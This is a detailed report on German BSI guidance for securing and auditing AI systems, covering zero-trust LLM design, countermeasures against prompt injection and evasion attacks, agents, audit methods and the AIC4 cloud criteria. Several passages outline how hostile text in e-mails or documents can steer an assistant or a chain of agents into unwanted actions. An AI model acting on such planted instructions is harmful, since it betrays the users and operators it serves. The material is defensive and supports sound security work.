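A zero-trust IT system checks every request for access, even when it comes from a user, device or program inside the organisation's network. In August 2025 the BSI and France's ANSSI published a joint paper applying this principle to LLMs. (Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) wrongly names the data protection authority CNIL as the French partner.) According to ANSSI's web page *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the two agencies recommend that operators limit the systems' access rights, make their decision-making transparent and keep critical decisions under human supervision.

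An operator of the e-mail assistant would first have to build a permission check outside the model. When the model generates a request to send a message, separate software would check whether the employee may send it to that recipient for that task. The operator would also need records that trace each action back to the message that prompted it, and a step where a person approves or rejects the action. The joint recommendation on human supervision is stricter than the generative AI paper, which presented the confirmation button only as an option.

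This approach is meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes control of the model. An assistant that stops for approval at every step saves little time, so the operator has to decide which actions are critical enough to require it. If the operator chooses too few, a hostile message can cause damage without triggering an approval request, but employees who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

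The BSI's November 2025 guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, gives more detail on the software around the model. Its readers operate a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to the BSI announcement that Paganini quotes. They usually have no control over the original training data, so they can't apply most of the developer measures in the generative AI paper. Deutscher Präventionstag reports that the BSI compiled the findings from public sources and considers the systematic approach the guide's main value. The guide combines individual countermeasures with design patterns, which are reusable ways of arranging a system's parts.

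The BSI sorts the countermeasures into four levels, according to ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary by an IT vendor. The first level covers the model and the system immediately around it. At this level, the operator filters the model's input and output and separates instructions from data, using either a structured prompt with fixed fields for each or markers around the outside text. The guide comes with a checklist and a baseline that includes minimal rights to act. Paganini also lists monitoring for unusual behaviour.

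Structured prompts and markers build on M12, in which the BSI suggests surrounding the user's input with random characters or special tags. They help the model distinguish the text it should treat as instructions. But the model still processes the fields and markers as part of its input, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them. A permission check in separate software does not have this weakness. An operator with a limited budget therefore has good reason to restrict the assistant's rights before refining its prompts, even though both measures belong to the baseline.

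The BSI does not promise that its countermeasures will stop every attack. According to Paganini, they make attacks harder and help to limit the damage. An auditor can easily check whether a model's inputs and outputs are filtered, but it is harder to find out how well the filters work. Suppose a tester sends 300 hostile messages and none succeeds. If these were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. However, that figure covers only known attacks. The BSI therefore recommends in M11 that organisations repeat their tests regularly and whenever someone discovers a new attack method.

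### Agents and models that find software flaws

An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps. The Landkreistag slides describe agents that delegate tasks, use software tools and outside data, and coordinate with other agents. Each ability adds a place where hostile text can enter or an action it can trigger. If one agent reads a manipulated document and passes its conclusions to a second, the second may receive the document's hostile instruction from a source it has been set up to trust.

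The January 2025 paper mentioned such systems only briefly, warning under R3 that an application with enough rights might make unwanted purchases or delete e-mails on its own. By 2026 agents had become a public concern. On 3 August, after an OpenAI agent had begun to act independently, the BSI and the domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers in cyberspace but also saw opportunities, according to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026).

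The Stuttgarter Zeitung reported that in October Plattner, the BSI's president, called for technical regulation to define an AI system's ownership, mandate and permissions. The 2025 paper covers permissions well, through M17. It partly covers the mandate, because under M16 employers should specify which AI services their staff may use and for what purpose. But none of the 20 measures requires an organisation to name the person responsible for a particular agent. This may matter little with a chatbot, since the employee who asks a question also reads the answer, but an agent may act overnight on a request from someone who has since left the company.

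The BSI's view of AI as a tool for hackers has changed more sharply. In an earlier assessment, the agency was critical but not alarmed, according to heise online's *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks*. The generative AI paper took a similar view in January 2025. Under R14, on malware, Alt and colleagues found no evidence that LLMs had noticeably increased the amount of malicious software. They argued that a successful attack still required broad, up-to-date expertise that generative AI could hardly replace.

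That assessment is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities in software. The news agency dpa reported in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) that the BSI expected significant consequences for the threat situation. Plattner had not yet been able to have the model tested and relied on conversations with its developers. According to Fame Systems' *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026), the BSI published a threat assessment in late June whose main finding was that AI is shifting the balance in favour of attackers.

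According to *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), an article by the e-mail provider mailbox on the BSI's annual situation report, companies had an average of only eight days to close a known vulnerability by mid-2026, down from almost two months a year earlier. The BSI now rates the overall situation "tense to critical". Its new threat index, set at 100 points for 2024, averaged 170 between July 2025 and June 2026. The index covers more than AI, so the rise does not measure the effect of AI alone.

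Eight days is short compared with ordinary maintenance schedules. If a company installs security updates every 30 days and the fix for a new flaw appears at a random point in that period, the company will take more than eight days to install it 73% of the time (22 of 30 cases). Eight days is an average, so attackers will exploit some flaws sooner and others much later, but a monthly routine designed for a two-month margin no longer offers much protection.

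The paper's measures against misuse do not help this company. Against malware generation (R14), the table lists steps such as better training data, filters and limited access to the model. Whoever develops or runs the attacker's model can take these steps, but the company under attack has no influence over them. It can only make its own systems harder to break into, and it can use AI to do so. The BSI's 2025 list of opportunities already included having LLMs examine code for known vulnerabilities and suggest improvements.

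### Listing risks and ranking them

The BSI describes the generative AI paper as a possible basis for a systematic risk analysis. It says companies and authorities should do their own analysis before using generative AI in their work, and that developers and operators should do one too. The BSI had already told the Bundestag in 2023 that such an analysis must depend on the individual use case, because the same risk can be trivial in one application and serious in another, and organisations differ in how much risk they will accept.

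The paper does not estimate the probability of each risk or the damage it could do, and it does not rank the risks by severity. Within each group, the BSI orders the risks by when they arise in the life cycle, so R1, dependency on the model's provider, is not necessarily the most important. The table marks two countermeasures for automation bias and 13 for training-data reconstruction, but these counts do not indicate which risk would harm an organisation more.

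An organisation has to supply the missing values itself. In an invented example, a press office and a clinic each rate likelihood and damage from 1 to 4 and multiply the two. The press office's assistant summarises public announcements. The office gives indirect prompt injection a likelihood of 3 and a damage of 1, for a score of 3, and scores poor output quality at 3 × 3 = 9. The clinic's assistant reads patients' e-mails and can answer them. The clinic also scores poor output quality at 9, but prompt injection at 3 × 4 = 12. Using the same list, the press office therefore ranks poor output quality as the greater risk, while the clinic ranks prompt injection higher.

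Removing the assistant's permission to send messages might lower the damage from 4 to 2 and the score from 12 to 6. Poor output quality then becomes the larger problem. The clinic still has to decide whether 6 is acceptable, and the paper gives no limit. An outside auditor could check that the clinic carried out the analysis and gave reasons for its scores, but another clinic could defend different numbers for the same assistant.

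The BSI gives some help with priorities. It distinguishes between "should" and "can", and it names the three conditions that make prompt injection especially dangerous. In its summary, it picks out eight subjects for special attention, including testing, sensitive data and manipulated inputs. But these are broad enough to cover most of the list, and the BSI does not rank them by importance.

The paper also describes how the BSI used an LLM to help translate it into English after considering the risks. Confidentiality was not a concern because the text was going to be public anyway, but a confidential draft would have required a different decision. Because the LLM could produce invented or incorrect content, staff proofread the translation before publication.

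## What can be audited in an AI system: the 2021 and 2022 whitepapers

Writing test procedures for an AI system requires knowing which of its properties an outsider can check. The BSI took up this question with the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. They held a workshop in October 2020 and published the results in May 2021.

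*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) focused on deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected processing elements. Its 22 authors came from the BSI, TÜV companies, research institutes, universities and industry. They concluded that there was no generally applicable set of criteria and tools for rigorously showing that such a system makes errors rarely enough. In May 2022 a second whitepaper proposed a way to record how auditable AI systems are.

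### Five phases of a system's life

The 2021 whitepaper divides the life cycle of a neural network into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. Auditors can infer what to look for in each phase from the problems it describes, although it does not contain a checklist.

| Phase | What the developer or operator does | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Defines the task, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk | The task definition, the risk analysis and the reasons for using a neural network |
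| Data | Collects, labels and pre-processes examples | Where the data came from, who had access to it, and whether it contains misleading patterns |
| Training | Chooses a network and its settings, often starting from someone else's model | The training code, the settings and the source of any pre-trained model |
| Evaluation | Tests the trained network on other data | The independence of the test data, and error rates for subgroups and under attack |
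| Operation | Builds the network into a larger system and maintains it | Input checks, query limits, logs, and rules for retraining and renewed testing |

For the planning phase, the authors define risk as the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. A failure that costs €1,000 and happens once in 1,000 uses and one that costs €1 million and happens once in a million uses both carry a risk of €1 per use. The risk analysis determines how much checking follows. If no failure can have critical consequences, the authors consider a safety assessment unnecessary. If the risk is too high, the developer may have to do without AI. An auditor therefore has good reason to begin with the risk analysis, because later checks may be skipped if the risk is underestimated.

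In the data phase, according to the whitepaper, poor data can lead to serious harm, although a common belief among practitioners is that it is at worst useless. A network learns whatever correlations it finds, including accidental ones and those an attacker has planted. Some of the remedies are organisational, such as security screening of developers and restricted access to the machines that store the data. An auditor can check these from personnel files and access records without understanding the network.

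Training is harder to audit because it follows no standard design process. Developers rely largely on intuition and experience to decide which settings to try and when to stop. An auditor can find out what the developer chose, but has no accepted rule for judging the choice. Analysis tools can find programming errors in the training code before they affect the model.

Developers also move back and forth between the phases, which can distort the evaluation. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the best score on 1,000 test images. If the versions' chance errors are independent, that score will be about 91.8% on average, although the version that achieved it is no better than the others. The auditor therefore needs to know how many versions the team tried on those images.

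### Tests on samples

Testers normally give a trained network selected inputs and compare its outputs with the correct answers. The results carry over to other inputs only if the test data come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive later. According to Berghoff and colleagues, this condition eventually fails unless the task is very limited.

Even where it holds, showing that failures are rare requires very large tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million random cases without a failure.

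An average can also hide poor performance for one group. One cited example is skin cancer detection, where a system may do much worse for Black patients than for others. In a hypothetical test with 9,500 light-skinned and 500 dark-skinned patients, a system that is right for 98% of the first group and 70% of the second has an overall accuracy of 96.6%. It would pass a criterion of 95% overall accuracy unless the auditor also set a minimum for each group.

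### Formal verification

Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that a network gives no unwanted output for a whole range of inputs. Researchers can most often prove pointwise robustness, which means that no evasion attack within a given size limit can change the output for one chosen input.

A proof covers every possible change, including those that a million tests would leave untried. The main technique in the whitepaper, abstract interpretation, achieves this by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values.

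For example, an invented network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. The neurons are never active together and each outputs at most 1, so the score never falls below 0.5.

A simple verification program might record only that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. It would then calculate the lowest possible score as

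1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5,

and could not confirm that the score always stays positive, although it does. The program can solve this by treating negative and positive inputs separately, since one neuron is then always 0 and the lowest score is 0.5. But each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases. With 30 such neurons there could be 2^30 cases, more than a billion.

Berghoff and colleagues describe the same trade-off between precision and computing time. In 2021, methods that gave a complete guarantee worked only for small to medium-sized networks. Researchers had mostly used them on classifiers with a simple structure and on changes to individual input values within fixed bounds. Work on rotated and shifted images had only begun.

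A proof of pointwise robustness also applies to only one input. Proving it for 1,000 photographs of traffic signs doesn't establish how the network will classify the next one. Proving that the whole system is robust would require covering all future inputs, which the authors consider infeasible in most practical applications. They add that robustness lacks a clear formal definition.

Developers can make proofs easier by including verification in the training procedure, an approach called certifiable training. But the proven property may not be the one that matters. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) recommends that audits check whether formal criteria match the application. For example, a guarantee against slight changes in colour does not cover a sign that someone has turned by ten degrees.

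### Explanations of decisions

Explanation methods calculate how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. The 2021 whitepaper distinguishes three kinds:

- Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output changes. The results depend heavily on the changes, some of which produce images unlike any the model would normally see.
- Surrogate methods, such as LIME, imitate the model with a simpler one that people can interpret. The explanation then depends on how well the imitation fits.
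- Structure-based methods, such as LRP, trace the output back through the network's layers. They need less computing time but require access to the inside of the model.

These methods have exposed models that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. One model recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, and another recognised pneumonia by the label "portable" on X-ray images. Both could have done well on test data that contained the same tag or label.

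Berghoff and colleagues also note that the methods weren't designed to show how several regions of an image work together. For example, if a network reacts only when a sticker and a shadow appear together, a map of important pixels may mark both without showing that the reaction depends on the combination.

Later work has made explanations look less suitable as audit evidence. The BSI raised doubts about them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), and *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can be unfaithful to the model, irrelevant or incoherent, and that what makes one good depends on its purpose and audience. An engineer looking for faults can use an imperfect explanation as a clue and test it, but an auditor who accepts it as proof may pass a faulty system.

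*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, examines the security weaknesses of explanation methods. Fabian Langer and his co-author Thora Markert, both of TÜViT, also took part in the traffic-sign trial that von Twickel presented in 2023. There the testers passed the classifier after looking at explanations for 60 images of each of 43 kinds of sign, or 2,580 in total. Checking more images would not remove the doubts about the method.

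### Drift after deployment

Drift is change in the data after a system goes into operation. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a car whose network was trained on summer pictures drives through snow. In other cases the correct answer changes too, for example when a new traffic rule gives an old sign a different meaning. A network can fail in either case, even if nobody has altered it.

One response is to let the model reject inputs that are far from its training data and about which it is uncertain, though Berghoff and colleagues point out that such inputs can be hard to identify. Another is to adapt the model with a small amount of new data. This can work for an artificial limb whose sensors have shifted slightly, because engineers can make strong assumptions about the change. Any mathematical guarantee depends on those assumptions.

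In online learning, a model updates itself with every new data point. It has to take in new information without losing older knowledge that is still useful. A sign classifier that adapts to three months of snow might become worse at recognizing signs in summer. Researchers have shown that simple models can balance new and old knowledge well, but guarantees again require very strong assumptions. Because the model keeps learning, attackers also have an ongoing opportunity to poison its data.

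An auditor's verdict applies only to a particular model under particular conditions. If a provider updates its model every week, an annual audit examines one version out of about 52. If the provider freezes the model, the audited version is still the one in use, but conditions may have changed since the test.

Recent work on this problem concerns the audit procedure more than the guarantees. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* presents CABCA, a specification for auditing a system throughout its life. It describes how to turn legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitor them continuously, for self-assessment, third-party assessment or certification. This could help people notice drift sooner. Some measurements will still need people, because software can count how often a sign classifier is uncertain, but someone has to label the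 images to find out how often it is wrong.

### Building a case from incomplete evidence

Since no single method gives a general guarantee, the 2021 whitepaper suggests combining several methods in a structured argument. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) framework, an assessor begins with a claim, collects evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a car's camera system reads stop signs reliably in heavy rain. The evidence might be a test with simulated rain, and the argument would be that the simulation is close enough to real rain. A variant called defeasible reasoning requires the assessor to also look for counterclaims. For example, the simulation may leave out drops on the lens, so the assessor would ask for a road test. This reduces the temptation to collect only favourable evidence.

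Where standards are missing, the approach has a clear advantage over a fixed checklist because the assessor can combine test results, code analysis, development records and past experience. But the assessor still has to decide when the argument is good enough, and two competent assessors may disagree.

Inspection companies have continued to work in this direction. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a final report on its part in a publicly funded project on driverless regional trains, describes how the company derived test criteria from standards and similar sources and assessed a sample safety case.

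### Trade-offs and the two strategies

Berghoff and colleagues regard trade-offs as the main obstacle to auditable AI. They give six examples.

| What someone wants | What it makes harder or more expensive |
|---|---|
| A more complex model | Interpretation and defence |
| A system for a wider range of tasks | Data collection, verification and training for robustness |
| Stronger defences | Good performance on ordinary inputs |
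| Constant behaviour despite drift | Maintenance, because of frequent retraining and tests |
| Full access for the auditor | Protection of the provider's intellectual property |
| Cheap external data and pre-trained models | Protection against backdoors |

The whitepaper recommends pursuing two strategies. Developers should choose favourable conditions for the task, and researchers should improve the available methods so that systems can also become safe under difficult conditions.

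Favourable conditions for an audit include a narrow task, a simple model, and an evaluator with full access to the model and its data. A shuttle that follows one route at low speed meets fewer kinds of signs and junctions than a car that can go anywhere. Its developer can collect more examples of each, and an auditor can test a larger share of the situations it will encounter. The whitepaper also stresses that developers and users must talk to each other to define the conditions properly.

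A provider can apply this strategy immediately, but has to give up some of the uses that made AI attractive. The restrictions also need auditing. If the evidence covers only dry roads, for example, somebody must check that the shuttle stops when it rains.

Suggested research topics include better metrics, more realistic simulations, synthetic training data and efficient ways to generate strong attacks. Another suggestion is to combine systems that work on different principles. If three systems each get a yes-or-no decision wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Three similar neural networks would probably do worse, because they tend to make the same errors.

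*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to address the conflict over access in audits of software with AI components. Such a proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider might use one to show that a secret model reached a certain accuracy on an agreed test. That would help protect trade secrets, but the auditor could not use the proof to look for weaknesses that the test does not cover.

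### The Certification Readiness Matrix

*Towards Auditable AI Systems: From Principles to Practice* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) summarised the second workshop and proposed a Certification Readiness Matrix, a table for rating how well auditors can examine an AI system. Its intended uses were to compare applications, follow progress over time and decide which research to support first.

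The rows list the phases of the life cycle and the system's surroundings (the organisation, the use case and the physical world). The columns list seven technical aspects. A cell might concern robustness during evaluation or traceability during the data phase. The whitepaper reports the overall results of the workshop as follows.

| Aspect | Meaning | Auditability in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including those specific to AI | Most work still open |
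| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Most work still open |
| Performance | Results on relevant measures, such as accuracy | Partly among the highest |
| Robustness | Ability to cope with natural variations, including unfamiliar situations | Most work still open |
| Interpretability and explainability | People's ability to understand how the system decides | Most work still open |
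| Traceability | Records of decisions, data, models and operation | Among the highest |
| Risk management | Analysis of risks and use of resources to reduce them | Among the highest |

The whitepaper fills in the matrix by rating each of the ten workshop talks in the cells that apply to it. A score of 0 (red) means that auditors cannot examine the aspect in that phase, and 10 (green) means that they can examine it fully. Each cell shows the highest score that any talk received, to indicate what was already possible in principle.

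The scores measure how well an auditor can assess a system, whatever the result. A system that is wrong half the time can still score highly for the auditability of its performance if the auditor has excellent methods for testing its accuracy. The matrix also sets no minimum score for putting a system into use.

These results are plausible because traceability and risk management resemble what auditors already examine in conventional IT, where they can read documents and ask who approved a decision. The aspects that are harder to audit depend on how a neural network behaves with untested inputs. The whitepaper predicted no breakthrough in the near future that would make these aspects fully auditable.

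### How far the scores can be trusted

The authors assigned the scores by intuition, drawing on their experience and technical knowledge. They had not yet worked out which requirements a system must meet to score, say, a 4 instead of a 6. They called the numbers rough estimates and warned readers not to give them too much weight.

Another problem is that the raters may be too optimistic about methods they know well, although that knowledge also makes them useful raters. According to the BSI, the speakers helped to write the whitepapers. One of the ten talks presented an audit catalogue from TÜV Austria, and two TÜV Austria employees are among the authors. The talks also predate the matrix, so the authors had to fit them into its categories afterwards.

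Taking the highest score pushes the results upwards. Suppose three talks concern the same cell, the true score is 4 for all of them, and the raters are equally likely to write 3, 4 or 5. The chance that at least one talk receives a 5 is

1 − (2/3)^3 ≈ 0.70.

With ten talks it would be about 98%. A high number in the combined matrix may therefore reflect one generous estimate.

A score may also come from a case unlike the others. One talk described a lane-keeping system in which 19 artificial neurons steer the car. Researchers could work out what each neuron contributed to a driving decision, which they cannot do for a large network. If that talk determined the score for interpretability, the score would be of little use for judging systems with millions of parameters. Even in this car, larger networks processed the camera images before the 19 neurons received them.

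A reader cannot check for such effects because the authors did not publish the scores for individual talks, saying they wanted to avoid misunderstandings. According to the BSI's summary page, *Towards Auditable AI Systems (2022)*, the matrix is a method for comparing use cases, and the whitepaper applies it to those from the workshop. But the published matrix shows only the combined result, so readers cannot use it to compare, for example, a skin cancer app with a border-control camera.

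According to the accounts of the talks, TÜV Austria's catalogue could handle only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Applying it to a skin cancer app raised problems with privacy and biased data. In biometrics, auditors could measure how often a system accepted the wrong person, but a system that very rarely did so could still be vulnerable to a deliberately manipulated image. Microsoft's method for managing AI development supported traceability and risk management directly, but security, robustness and explainability only indirectly.

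The authors planned to produce a full list of scoring requirements within a year. In June 2023 von Twickel was still presenting the 2022 matrix. He proposed comparing several matrices to show how use cases differ and how research progresses, and announced a workshop on generative AI for that November. In September 2025 the BSI's overview page still listed only the 2021 and 2022 whitepapers. Without published scoring rules, a rise in a score from 5 to 7 could reflect better methods or a different rater.

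### One use case with its ratings

The BSI did publish ratings for individual use cases in a separate project on cars. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues compared ten driving functions to find one suitable for a trial audit. They rated five categories in words instead of on the matrix's scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the function they chose, a traffic-sign assistant, beside the two other finalists.

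| Category | Traffic-sign assistant | Lane keeping | Road-user detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to safety | Low | High | High |
| Complexity/auditability | Simple | Medium | Complex |
| Ease of attack | Simple | Simple | Medium |
| Resources needed | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Usefulness of results for other cases | Medium | Medium | Medium |

"Simple" in the second row means that testers need relatively little effort to determine the assistant's residual risk. In the third row it means that the assistant is relatively easy to attack, which is a drawback for drivers but makes it convenient for a trial. The assistant has low safety relevance because it only displays signs and does not control the car. All the ratings are relative to the other functions compared, so "low" does not mean that an error would be harmless.

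The team valued feasibility most, so it chose the assistant. This was sensible for a first attempt and follows the strategy of choosing favourable conditions, but the trial therefore provides little evidence about lane keeping or pedestrian detection, where an error can be fatal.

The assistant then failed its accuracy tests in simulated rain and under attack. These failures are consistent with the "simple" rating, because the audit was feasible and led to clear verdicts. But they are weak evidence about the assistants in cars on the road, because the testers had trained a standard network on the standard collection of German signs without adding altered images to make it more robust. They also examined only the classifier, which would normally receive the part of the image containing a sign from another component.

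The strength of the attack, which the testers set with a budget of 0.3, also matters. If that refers to colour values between 0 and 1, as is usual, the attack could change each value by up to 76 of 255 brightness levels, which people would easily notice. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was purely digital and that tests with physical changes to signs are more important.

### From use cases to a toolbox

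The 2021 whitepaper had recommended starting with selected critical use cases, generalising the results, and building a modular toolbox for other applications. Technical guidelines would follow, and then standards. The car projects put this plan into practice.

The BSI began with AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project with the car supplier ZF and TÜViT. Testing standards for such systems "cannot be developed on paper", the BSI department head Silke Bargstädt-Franke said in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. The agency wanted partners who could identify practical problems in operation. It published the final results in December 2022. On its *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) page, the BSI said it had to limit the project to certain aspects of the automotive field because the subject was so complex.

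The partners produced 50 requirements and a software toolbox that testers can extend. They sorted the requirements by the four risk levels of an existing car safety standard, so auditors can select those that suit a particular system. They also estimated the work needed to adapt each requirement to another use case.

Those estimates show where a modular toolbox will save the most effort. The requirement for independent training and test data needs only minor changes between applications, because it applies equally to a sign reader and a medical app. The requirement to stay within an allowed worst-case error needs major changes because, although testers can reuse the software for running an attack, experts have to choose the conditions and the threshold again for every application.

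A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. Von Twickel said it aimed to study more complex examples, test industrial systems, examine current defences and produce a technical guideline for approving vehicles. A year after the planned end date, the BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* page linked only to the results of the preparatory project, which the BSI described as a first step towards such a guideline. The work had by then produced requirements, a toolbox and a trial audit, but the page listed no finished guideline.

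### What had changed by 2025 and 2026

Audit methods developed more slowly than the law. The second whitepaper, published while the AI Act was still a draft, called for audit methods for all the Act's requirements to be ready within two to three years. In December 2025, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still found few concrete ways to turn the Act's general requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out (*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*). They saw this as one reason why some member states were better prepared than others, and proposed a structured mapping from requirements to checks. The BSI's 2026 draft framework, A5, is another attempt to standardise such assessments.

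A mapping shows an assessor which test belongs to which requirement. It can make audits more consistent even if the tests remain limited, but testing samples cannot prove how a system will handle all future inputs. Inspection companies do not promise such proof. In DEKRA's *AI in vehicles* (2025), Xavier Valero, the company's director of AI, warned that the failure of AI systems "can never be ruled out" and called for strict testing and validation. An auditor can still establish how a system performed under stated conditions, who decided that this was good enough, and what the operator will do when the conditions change.

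## The AIC4 criteria for AI cloud services

The BSI published AIC4 on 2 February 2021, three months before the first whitepaper on auditable AI systems, so it wrote the criteria while it and its partners were still working out what an auditor of a neural network could check. This helps to explain why most of the criteria concern things auditors already knew how to examine, such as risk analyses, records and responsibilities, and why the provider decides how good a model has to be.

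The catalogue is for auditors, providers of AI services, and customers who rent those services over the internet. The customers have to carry out their own risk analysis but, as the BSI notes, usually lack the information to evaluate the provider's safeguards. They cannot look at the training data or ask the developers why they accepted a certain error rate. An independent auditor can examine these matters once, on behalf of all the customers.

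### Services and methods

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is designed for AI services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve step by step with training data. These methods include random forests, boosting and deep neural networks. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions learned from a different random part of the data. In boosting, developers train simple models one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Typical applications are sorting images, marking areas within them, and processing text or speech.

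Federated learning and reinforcement learning are outside the catalogue's explicit focus. AIC4 requires a provider to document where its data came from and assess how credible they are, which is hard in federated learning because the provider never sees the participants' data. The BSI accepts that the data management criteria would need changes for federated learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from rewards, often without a fixed collection of labelled examples, so criteria on labelling and on separate training and test data do not fit it well.

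The gap in AIC4's coverage of reinforcement learning matters more now than in 2021, because developers often use this method to refine large language models after their initial training. AIC4 can apply to these models because they are deep neural networks that process text, but an auditor would have to adapt the criteria for the reinforcement learning stage.

AIC4 is voluntary. The BSI suggests considering it if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the service uses machine learning intensively, or in places that may affect its information security. The second is that customers need to know how the service uses machine learning to judge whether it suits them. A storage service that uses machine learning to detect malware in uploads would meet the first condition, but one that uses it only to suggest file names would probably meet neither.

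Some services leave part of the work to the customer. Cognigy makes chatbot software that the auditing firm PwC audited against AIC4. Cognigy explains on its marketing page *Explainable AI* that users of such a platform train their own language models and design the dialogues. A provider could therefore meet every criterion while a customer builds a poor chatbot from only a few examples.

### The link to C5

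AIC4 contains only criteria specific to AI and relies on C5 for everything else. The BSI gives the example of C5 criterion OIS-06, which requires a cloud provider to have systematic risk management. AIC4 criterion SR-02 builds on this by requiring the provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its existing risk management. For example, a provider whose risk register covers stolen passwords and data centre fires would have to add manipulated images and poisoned training data.

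The BSI calls C5 both the framework and the prerequisite for AIC4, although a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue. A customer usually needs both audit reports, because tests of a model are of little use if an intruder can log in to the server and replace it, and securing the server doesn't stop someone with an ordinary account from fooling the classifier running on it.

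AIC4 builds on the BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). The BSI has since issued C5:2026 but has not updated AIC4, so auditors using the new edition should check that AIC4's references to C5 criteria, such as OIS-06, still match the intended criteria.

### Seven areas and 39 criteria

In *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Mock, Schmitz and colleagues compared AIC4 with the ALTAI questions, the first draft of the AI Act and a draft standard for AI management systems. They list 39 AIC4 criteria by title. They work at the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and Microsoft, a cloud provider, sponsored them at the time.

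| Area | Number of criteria | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | 7 | Find threats to the model and its training, test for them and reduce the risk | SR-02: risk exposure assessment |
| Performance and functionality | 10 | Make sure the service does its task well enough | PF-01: definition of performance requirements |
| Reliability | 6 | Keep the service running and deal with incidents | Second criterion: logging of model requests |
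| Data quality | 6 | Make sure that data suit the task | Fifth criterion: data annotation |
| Data management | 4 | Control where data come from and who has access | DM-02: data access management |
| Explainability | 2 | Explain decisions as far as the application requires | EX-01: assessment of the required degree of explainability |
| Bias | 4 | Prevent systematic errors from seriously affecting function or security | First criterion: conceptual assessment of bias |

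Mock and colleagues mention eight areas but name only these seven, possibly because they also count the preliminary criteria that refer to C5. They list the titles without numbers, but the order matches every identifier that they or the BSI mention elsewhere, so the two robustness tests should be SR-04 and SR-05.

Performance and functionality is the largest area. The provider must set performance goals that suit the application, choose a suitable model, know its limits and correct problems such as overfitting. It must also monitor performance in operation and retrain or change the service if necessary. One criterion covers software that chooses and trains models automatically. Another covers the effects of automated decisions and requires that people be able to change what the service has decided.

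The catalogue's proposed metrics include accuracy, sensitivity and error rate, according to Cognigy. The choice of metric can matter more than the target value. Suppose 10 of 1,000 product photos show weapons. A classifier that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its sensitivity, the share of weapon photos it flags, is zero. A provider whose performance goal is "98% accuracy" would meet it with this useless model. An auditor would see the problem from the goal's definition if they knew how rare weapons are among the photos.

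The reliability criteria resemble ordinary IT management, with backups of the data and the model, plans for incidents, and roles that allow only authorised people to overwrite the service's outputs. The data quality criteria cover development and operation. If customers supply data, the provider must tell them what quality the service needs.

The data management criteria require the provider to record where its data come from and to protect them with measures such as access rights and encryption. The BSI explains that an AIC4 audit does not assess whether a service processes personal data lawfully. A provider could therefore satisfy DM-02 by protecting photographs that it collected unlawfully.

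### How a criterion is built

Each criterion consists of a requirement and supplementary information on how a provider can meet it. According to Mock and colleagues, the BSI regards the criteria together as minimum requirements for professional use of AI. A provider that leaves out a whole area therefore falls short of the minimum.

The supplementary information often makes an abstract requirement easier to test. Mock and colleagues found AIC4's requirements for training and validation more concrete than those in the other three documents. For example, AIC4 calls for validation on a "golden" dataset, a trusted reference collection that developers check the model against. It also requires the provider to examine how performance varies between parts of the input space. For a photo classifier, that could mean measuring performance separately on bright and dark pictures.

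Many requirements are conditional. The provider must monitor logged data "where applicable", set rules for labelling if it uses labelled data, and explain decisions to the extent appropriate. The catalogue needs these conditions because it covers services as different as speech recognition and image sorting, but they leave the provider to decide whether and how far a requirement applies. An auditor who finds no monitoring has to determine whether the provider forgot it or had a good reason to consider it inapplicable.

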